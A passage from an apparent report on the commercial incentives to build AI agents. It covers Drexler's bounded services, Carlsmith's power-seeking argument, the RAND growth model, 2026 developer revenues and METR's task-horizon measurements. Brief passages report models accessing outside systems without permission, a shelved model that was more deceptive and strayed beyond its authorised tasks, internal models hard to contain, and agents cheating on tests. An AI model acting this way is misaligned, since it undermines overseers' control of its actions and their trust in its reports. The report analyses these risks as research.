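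Gwern finds the same advantage throughout machine learning. Models do better when they can choose which parts of an input to attend to and how long to keep computing. The Go program AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then explore positions that no human game contained. Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always limit itself to answering questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it leaves out the agent's cost and the harm it might do.

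I find this claim persuasive about training and much less so about products.

Gwern uses "action" both for choices a program makes internally and for changes it makes outside the computer. A model that chooses which part of a photograph to examine is acting only in the first sense. AlphaGo learned by playing, but it can simply display the move it recommends. A developer could therefore train a system with an agent's methods and sell it as a tool. Gwern answers that no sharp boundary separates a program from its surroundings, and that a program can do more with each layer it controls. Programming supports this, since a model that can run its code and read the errors gives better answers than one that can't. Language models complicate his case, because they acquired most of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, without acting at all.

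### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to both a single all-purpose agent and a mere adviser. These services would be a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text, driving a car or designing a part. Some of these systems are agents, but he denied that anyone needs a single general agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world.

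Drexler argued that buyers want a service of a certain scope, quality and reliability at a certain price, and have no reason to care whether one mind provides all of it. No single service needs every skill, and when new demands require new skills, AI can increasingly develop the new services. Developers can test each component separately, reuse the ones that work and have independent systems check one another. A general agent would need all the same abilities in a form that is harder to inspect, so he concluded that it offers "no compelling value".

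Drexler also answered the argument from speed. Competition pushes people to give up control of fast, tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares, but strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. An executive can choose among them quickly when necessary, or approve in advance a plan that allows for fast responses. Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority and lose little by doing so.

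Today's agents fit several of these premises. Firms buy them to reconcile accounts or fix code, and most runs end when the task does. Developers also train one model centrally and run many copies of it, much as Drexler expected from the example of self-driving cars. If N cars pool their experience, they gather the same amount in 1/N of the time, and the training cost per car falls to 1/N. Spoke's division of labour also fits his view of strategy, since the agent would follow up on the paperwork while people decide how tall to build.

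The least accurate premise so far is that breadth would come from combining specialised parts. Drexler thought a general agent would need conceptual breakthroughs, whereas services would come from ordinary engineering. Developers instead got breadth from general models. Anthropic turned a programming agent into an office agent largely by changing what the same kind of system could access. Once a developer has such a model, a general agent may be cheaper to build than a hundred separate services.

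People have also wanted to give agents open-ended goals. Drexler warned that people might build adaptive agents to pursue such goals, such as "money-maximizers". Mollick's business trial was a modest version, with an income target and a human who could stop it. Someone who wants income has an obvious use for such an agent, even if the economy as a whole could get the same goods from bounded services.

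The two futures are also hard to tell apart. Drexler's complete system includes a service that coordinates all the others behind a seamless interface, which would look very much like a general agent to a customer. The remaining difference would be how well people could test and limit the system's parts, and customers may not pay extra for that. Drexler himself thought general agents would probably arrive "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to build them.

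### How much the arguments about risk need

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses commercial incentive as a premise. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith put the chance of strong incentives to build and deploy such systems at 80%, if they become feasible by 2070. He argued that they would be useful, that they might be easier to develop than the alternatives, and that planning might emerge in sophisticated systems even if no one aimed for it.

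This premise is demanding because the incentive has to favour the whole combination. An agent that matches invoices can be commercially useful without understanding power. If Drexler is right that bounded services would satisfy most buyers, Carlsmith's 80% for this premise is too high. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to reach his original estimate of about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070, so halving this one would halve the total. But the premise can hold even if tools sell well, as long as some capable developers have strong reasons to build the more dangerous systems.

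*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Alan Chan and colleagues, relies on a much weaker claim, that developers have reasons to make systems somewhat more agentic. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it when its designers leave more of the method unspecified, when it affects the world without a person in between, when it pursues a goal, and when it plans further ahead. The weaker claim is enough because the harms the paper discusses, such as slow damage to people with little say in how a system works, don't require superhuman planning. Products like Operator and Claude Cowork are already agentic enough for the argument to apply, and even a market made up entirely of Drexler's services could be.

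### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

How much would an economy give up by staying with tools? Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared two extreme cases. In Tool World, AI only ever assists people. In Agent World, it can replace any worker or researcher. The difference appears in the equations for output:

**Tool World: Y = Kᵅ(AH)¹⁻ᵅ**

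**Agent World: Y = Kᵅ(A(H + ωN))¹⁻ᵅ**

Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of agents, each of which does the work of ω people, and α is 0.35. The human workforce grows slowly in both worlds, but in Agent World the economy can also add workers by buying computing hardware, which gets cheaper every year. Agents also do research, which raises A, although new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

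Nobody knows the values of the most important quantities, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 with values drawn from wide ranges. For instance, an agent could equal one to ten workers, and spending on AI hardware could be 0.3% to 10% of GDP.

| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
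| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy is about three and a half times as large as Tool World's by 2045, but a minority of simulations with explosive growth pull that average up. An economy that grew at the median Agent World rate for 20 years would be only about 1.65 times as large as one that grew at the Tool World rate. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of the simulations, because agents are inefficient and computing is scarce.

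The assumptions heavily favour agents. Sytsma assumes that they are safe and do what people want, that they are perfect substitutes for human workers, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or political resistance. If people and agents needed each other to get work done, the size of the human workforce would limit growth in Agent World too. The assumptions also limit the benefits of tools. In the model, tools make researchers 10% to 90% more productive but do nothing directly for anyone else, so an assistant that saves an accountant two hours adds nothing to output. Sytsma acknowledges that faster growth in Agent World is unsurprising, since the model defines Tool World as limited by the human population.

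Even so, the study's case for agents isn't overwhelming. Sytsma calculated that the safety or other unmodelled benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's current GDP, depending on the planner's attitude to risk, to make up for its lower output through 2045. That is a small amount if the alternative carries a real chance of catastrophe, although it would be larger if the comparison ran past 2045.

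These are possible gains to society, and a developer would not collect them as revenue. GDP counts all output, whoever receives the income, and much of the growth in Agent World comes from ideas that other firms could use. Competition between developers would pass more of the gain on to buyers. A developer could also profit by taking customers from a company that sells tools, even if its agent adds little to GDP. Sales of agents are therefore better evidence of a developer's incentive to build them than any growth model.

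### Can developers resist the pressure?

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, strongly rejected the common description of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but none can risk doing so alone. The online article *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives a simpler explanation, that developers build agents because it "makes business sense" and users want them. If that is right, an agreement among developers would not be enough, because many of them would be giving up something they want. Someone would have to change which systems are profitable, offer a better product or forbid the riskiest systems, and there are proposals of each kind.

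In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that engineers, executives and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people and too little into machines that help people do new things. Workers whom a machine can replace lose bargaining power, and with it their share of income and political influence, while those it assists keep that power because the machine's owner still needs them. Brynjolfsson blames the imbalance partly on policy, since the United States taxes income from labour more heavily than income from capital, and he would end that difference.

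The reply is that a firm doesn't choose software for its effect on workers' bargaining power, and the same model can either assist workers or replace them. Twenty agents under one supervisor do both, since they assist her and replace the people who used to do the work. A tax change could still alter decisions where the two options cost nearly the same, such as the choice between an assistant and an unreliable agent. It would matter much less where delegating to an agent saves hundreds of dollars a task. Limiting AI to advice could also lower total output, as it does in Ide and Talamàs's economic model.

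*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a different product, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Unlike Karnofsky, the paper doesn't assume that a powerful system will be a tool unless somebody gives it the power to act. It proposes training the system differently so that it has no goals of its own. The change in training matters because, as *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues, training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its engineers intended.

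A buyer who wants finished work would still have to act on the answers, or connect the system to software that does. Bengio and his co-authors partly address this by proposing Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if the chance is too high. This is probably its most promising commercial use, but proposing it means accepting that other companies will sell agents. If the guardrail worked well, it would also reduce the cost of checking agents, making it more attractive to delegate work to them.

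*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. It ranks systems by autonomy, from models that have no influence on what a program does next to systems that write and run their own new code. Mitchell and colleagues oppose developing systems that can write and run code outside limits set in advance, and favour agents that leave some control with people.

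Firms would give up the least under this proposal. In the invoice example, the agent stopped to ask only once, and the manager still got most of her afternoon back. It is hard to decide which limits count. Programming agents already write and run their own code, so the line depends on what they can access and when they must ask for permission. Each of those limits takes up somebody's time, so a firm that sees a competitor drop an approval step without visible harm will be tempted to drop it too.

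## What developers earn from agents, and what holds them back

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $5 billion a year earlier. Agents, especially programming agents, account for a good part of that growth.

### Revenue in late 2026

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, and US law holds a company to what it tells investors in that filing, known as an S-1. OpenAI is still private, so its figures mostly come from people who have seen its accounts. The table takes Anthropic's figures from the summary of its amended filing in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and OpenAI's from an unnamed source in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

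| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Compared with a year earlier | About 12 times as much | Nearly 3 times as much |

The two companies have counted revenue differently in the past, so each one's growth is more certain than the gap between them.

Revenue growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, but its growth then slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms, from $6.9 billion added that quarter to $5.4 billion the next. OpenAI's growth seems to have stalled later and more abruptly. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company's annualised run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November,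 roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own expectations.

A run rate is a short period's revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. It can be accurate, as Anthropic's was in May. The company announced a run rate of $47 billion that month, according to a list compiled by Willison (2026), and its second-quarter revenue times four is $46.4 billion. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate.

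It is harder to establish how much of this comes from agents, because agents and chatbots run on the same models and are often billed together. In February, the programming agent Claude Code had a revenue run rate of over $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's $14 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That share was rising, since Claude Code's revenue had more than doubled in six weeks while the company's grew by a little over half. If the share had stayed at 18%, Claude Code would have earned about $3 billion in the third quarter. This estimate leaves out Claude Cowork and every agent that other companies build on Anthropic's models, so the true share for agents is probably much higher. It may well be more than half, though these figures aren't enough to establish that.

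Business customers' share of OpenAI's revenue passed 50% in the third quarter, earlier than the company had projected. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) credits programming agents, the GPT-5.6 Sol model and ChatGPT Work.

### What is on sale, and what Anthropic told investors

| Product | Developer | Main use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI | Tasks in a web browser | January 2025 |
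| Claude Code | Anthropic | Programming | Preview in February 2025, general release in May 2025 |
| Codex | OpenAI | Programming | May 2025 |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic | Office work | Preview in January 2026 |
| ChatGPT Work | OpenAI | Office work | On sale by the third quarter of 2026 |

AI products are becoming less clearly divided into chatbots and agents. In September 2026, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat application, so that a user can ask a question and then hand over a long task in the same conversation. Anthropic says Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

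In the S-1, Anthropic describes its agents to investors as "Virtual Collaborators", a term close to the one Amodei used at Davos, and defines them as systems that work alongside people on complex, multi-step tasks. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company wants to give Claude increasingly open-ended assignments that last for weeks, and eventually to run millions of copies at once.

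An S-1 is partly a sales document, so this is better evidence of what Anthropic thinks investors will pay for than of what it will be able to deliver. Investors paid $81.3 billion for shares when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The company's market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion that day. That is about 29 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a price that makes sense only if revenue keeps growing for years.

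### Charging for work instead of seats

Companies usually buy software by the seat, paying a fixed monthly price for each employee who uses it. A developer that charges this way earns nothing extra when an employee gives an agent a longer task, and loses money if the task uses enough computing. If the developer charges per token instead, its revenue grows with use. Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen.

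Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. For the 200-step task from the first section, suppose the model writes half of the 200,000 tokens in the record and rereading earlier text costs a tenth of the normal input price.

| | Tokens | Cost at full price | Cost with the rereading discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier text, reread at each step | 19.9 million | $159.20 | $15.92 |
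| New text to read | 0.2 million | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Text the model writes | 0.1 million | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Total | | $164.80 | $21.52 |

Even with the discount, rereading makes up most of the bill, and its cost grows faster than the length of the task. A 400-step task would cost about $75, three and a half times as much as a task half as long, unless the harness shortens the record by summarising it. A developer whose agents can stay on course for longer therefore gains in two ways, because customers can delegate more tasks and each task uses more tokens per step.

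According to Rijo, employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each business user of Claude Enterprise who doesn't write code. If an employee delegated one 200-step task every working day, the monthly cost would be about $450. The employer would still be far better off if each task would otherwise have taken the employee eight hours at $60 an hour, as in the earlier example.

Under token pricing, customers pay developers for an agent's mistakes and failed attempts as well as its progress. A developer could instead charge per result, such as each invoice matched or customer complaint resolved, and bear the cost of failure itself. An agent that costs $21.52 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs about $24 per success, while one that succeeds half the time costs about $43. Charging per result therefore rewards reliability directly, but it only works where both sides can agree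 on what counts as a result, which is much easier for a support ticket than for a market analysis.

Competition discourages developers from wasting tokens. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Customers must therefore run about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much as before, and developers have been betting that they will.

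### Data centres that subscriptions can't fill

By the time of the amended filing, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is more than all private US firms were investing in software in a year, and about six times the $146.6 billion Anthropic had available in cash, short-term investments and credit. One equipment lease comes to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

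Per-user subscriptions alone would probably not cover these payments. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would come to $90 billion a year. Anthropic would need about 100 million business users paying $75 a month just to cover them, before salaries and other expenses. If each user delegated one 200-step task per working day, about 17 million users would be enough. This is why developers are interested in work that firms now pay wages for.

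Developers signed the contracts because they already expected to sell agents, so using the spending to explain the incentive is somewhat circular. But once signed, the contracts add to the incentive. Some require Anthropic to pay for years even for capacity it doesn't use, while much of its revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment. Such a company needs products that use a lot of computing, and long-running agents are the obvious ones. It would be in serious trouble if it decided after signing that only assistants were safe to sell.

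OpenAI is under more immediate pressure. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that the company's adjusted losses widened in the third quarter even as revenue reached a record. Forlini relays a projection that OpenAI will use up $45 billion in cash this year. With $130 billion on its balance sheet, it could continue at that rate for almost three years. But it has had trouble completing its latest $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and the valuation.

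### What waiting costs

In 2026 OpenAI slipped behind Anthropic by some measures, then grew faster as Anthropic's growth slowed, though OpenAI's revenue stayed well below Anthropic's. *The Straits Times* credits OpenAI's recovery to competitive models, aggressive price cuts and "a greater focus on AI agents". By the end of November OpenAI's growth had stalled, which the *Wall Street Journal* attributed at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester was very impressed by how well it used a computer, but wrote that he "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming.

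Customers can act on such opinions quickly because most of them pay for what they use. Large customers matter most. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September, and the top five supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Google's Neon model has been gaining users since late November, and in December Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

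Open-weight models limit how long a developer can charge a premium without improving its own models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that on December 3 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and Ergo about six. A benchmark gap is not the same as a gap in usefulness, and a company that has connected an agent to its files and approval rules won't switch for a small saving. But if a developer released nothing for a year, its customers would probably compare its product with a much cheaper one that was about as good.

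This kind of competition rewards better agents, but it is not evidence that tools would fail commercially, since a developer could also lose customers to a rival with a better assistant. The pressure favors agents because programming, where the most money is, is also the work that customers can most easily delegate and check.

### Agents that help to build their successors

Developers have a reason to build agents even if they never sell them, because they can use them in their own work. Anthropic said in its October filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

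The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, since an agent can write ten times as much code as a person to do the same thing. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic used a broader measure, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "led" covers a range of arrangements, so the increase is more informative than the 26% figure itself. The estimate doesn't measure how much faster research goes as a result, which the evaluation group METR has estimated separately.

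A developer that gets such help can improve its next model sooner, sell more of it and spend the proceeds on more computing for research. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that this loop is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

Internal use gives developers a reason to build agents, but not necessarily to release them. If an agent is worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product, the developer may prefer to use scarce computing power for its own research. Keeping the agent private also prevents rivals from using it.

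### Costs, prices and the shortage of computing

Agents are expensive to run, and Anthropic couldn't get enough computing at a good price in the third quarter. Its operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion, more than its revenue did, and a $974 million operating profit turned into a $567 million loss. The company mainly blamed short-term computing purchases, which cost $5 billion according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Another $2 billion came from non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and staff pay in shares, Anthropic still made a profit, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%.

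Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. The loss is modest for one quarter, but such losses add up if rivals keep cutting prices.

Falling prices and the shortage of computing give developers little reason to stop selling agents. Lower prices make more tasks worth delegating, and the shortage makes developers want to build more data centres. But costs influence which agents they sell and to whom. A developer short of computing will favour programmers, who pay for heavy use, over office workers on cheap subscriptions.

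### Who pays when an agent goes wrong

Liability could be a stronger deterrent. Anthropic told investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, and whether courts will enforce the liability limits in Anthropic's contracts. It also warned that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems.

Anthropic would take in about $22 on the 200-step task and keep about $3 of it if its 15% adjusted margin applied. If Anthropic had to pay for a single unnoticed error that cost the customer $10,000, it would lose the profit from about 3,100 such tasks. The better agent in the earlier delegation example makes unnoticed errors of that size in 0.4% of tasks, or about 12 times in 3,100.

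But liability for ordinary errors would probably raise prices more than it reduced sales. At that error rate, the developer would have to add about $40 to the price of each task. The customer already bears that $40 as an expected loss, so a firm that gained from delegating before would still gain. Liability would also give the developer a direct incentive to reduce errors, which it mostly lacks now.

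Nobody can spread very large losses over enough tasks to cover them. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Such an event could bankrupt the developer, which would then pay for only part of the damage, so even unlimited liability wouldn't make it take all of the damage into account.

Agents have acted without their developers' authorisation, and people have misused them. Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its model accessed real outside systems without permission during security testing. By the company's own estimate, customers whom it later caught breaking its usage policies supplied between 5% and 7% of this year's revenue. On first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, that is between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion, so stricter enforcement would reduce its revenue. In October the Federal Trade Commission,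 the US consumer protection regulator, demanded information from Anthropic on privacy, product safety and security. So far these problems have led to warnings to investors and an inquiry, but there is no sign of a large fall in sales.

### Governments and the developers' own delays

The US government has shown that it can take an agent off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order from the same month describes a voluntary framework and disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. The commercial damage was small. Anthropic's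 withdrawal lasted 19 days, and Blake credits GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the products behind OpenAI's record quarter.

OpenAI made a costlier decision on its own when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

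Those faults would also make an agent a bad product. A firm that delegates work to a deceptive agent has to check everything it does, so safety and commercial interest at least partly coincided here. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its run rate was flat over the same two months. The missing October release may have contributed, but the *Journal* explained that customers disliked the model that did come out.

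Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

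A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the S-1 as saying that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, so the training delay was a real change. Its effect on the technology may be slight. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because other research could continue during the six-week pause. Existing agents also stayed on sale, and on December 4 Anthropic's shares were still 45% above their offer price.

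Anthropic's structure gives it more freedom to make such decisions than most listed companies have. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust that can choose a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't vote to force a release, but they can sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money for those data centres.

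Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want the companies to hold back more. Axios reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many people at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have had difficulty containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

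Employees have leverage that outside critics lack, even if "many" means only a vocal minority. Anthropic lists as a business risk that staff who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt the company was not living up to its values.

Together, these decisions have barely slowed sales of agents so far. They delayed new models by a few weeks at a time, and customers kept buying existing ones. Prices, the supply of computing and customers' opinions of each model explain more of the slowdown in revenue. Mowshowitz, for example, attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter mainly to disappointing models and a stronger OpenAI.

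Anthropic's pause on general releases could matter more than earlier delays because it has no end date. If it lasts only until January, few customers will notice. If it lasts for most of 2027 and rivals keep releasing, Anthropic will probably lose programming customers first, since they compare models most closely. If the other leading developers also pause, buyers will have to wait for agents those companies have already built, and open-weight developers will have time to catch up with the agents already on sale.

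## How long a task AI agents can finish alone

How much work a firm can delegate to the agents already on sale depends partly on how long a task they can finish. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the tasks behind such figures involve software and have results that a program can check.

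### How METR measures a horizon

For most of 2026 METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. The SWAA collection supplies 66 very short tasks, HCAST supplies 157 that cover most of the range, and RE-Bench supplies five machine-learning research problems in which the agent has to optimise something. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions and an automatic test of success.

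METR measures how long the tasks take people by hiring professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finished in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long. If METR has no successful human attempt, someone with relevant expertise estimates the time.

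METR then connects the model to a harness, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and has the model attempt every task in the main suite about six times, for roughly a thousand runs in total. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR rescores those. The process takes at least a week or two.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

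**p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the model's results, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is S-shaped when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten to twenty.

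The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1 and the 50% horizon is ten hours, the 80% horizon is two and a half hours, and the model has a one-in-three chance of completing a 20-hour task. A smaller β flattens the curve and makes the 80% horizon a smaller fraction of the 50% horizon.

### What a ten-hour horizon does not mean

METR's time horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes a person. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up fewer things, so a model with a ten-hour horizon doesn't need to run for ten hours.

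A model with a ten-hour time horizon cannot do ten hours of an experienced employee's work. The people METR times have never seen the project before, so they spend part of the ten hours learning their way around it. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the code might finish much faster, and an agent would have to match that person to be worth as much to the firm.

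A long list of short tasks isn't a long task either. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. Much of the invoice example from the first section splits up the same way. Reading 140 invoices might take the finance manager all afternoon, but each one takes only a minute or two. Only reconciling the leftovers depends on the earlier work.

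Finally, the horizon doesn't measure the share of jobs that an agent could do. Most jobs include tasks unlike any in the suite, such as dealing with colleagues, and METR expects horizons on different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### From four minutes to a working week

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. A revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The new title makes it clearer that the paper covers software tasks.

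In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the new estimates METR published for five models. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
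| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The January figures for the strongest models may be a little high, because in March METR corrected a mistake in its analysis that had overstated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. The change of task suite made a bigger difference, raising GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% from 2 hours 18 minutes on the old tasks.

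By spring the best models were beating the new suite too. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the results.

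On November 20, METR published a new suite of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On these tasks, the length of task that AI agents can finish alone doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal.

| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, from 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
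| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 suite | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

Progress in recent years has clearly been faster than the original seven-month doubling trend, but it is less clear whether progress is still speeding up. The November estimate of the doubling time is about 110 days, which lies between the two estimates from Time Horizon 1.1, but it is based on different tasks. Small differences in doubling time produce very different forecasts for 2028, which is one reason forecasters disagree so much.

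### From half the time to nearly always

A firm usually wants better than a 50% chance of success. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would do only as well as the weaker agent in the earlier delegation example. That agent saved the firm far less than the one that succeeded nine times in ten.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another. Suppose that every minute of human work in a task carries the same small risk that the agent will ruin it. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by H, the 50% horizon:

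**p(t) = 2^(−t/H)**

Small risks compound here as they did over the 100-step task in the first section. Rearranging the formula gives t = H × log₂(1/p), the task length at which the success rate is p.

| Success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | With a 40-hour horizon |
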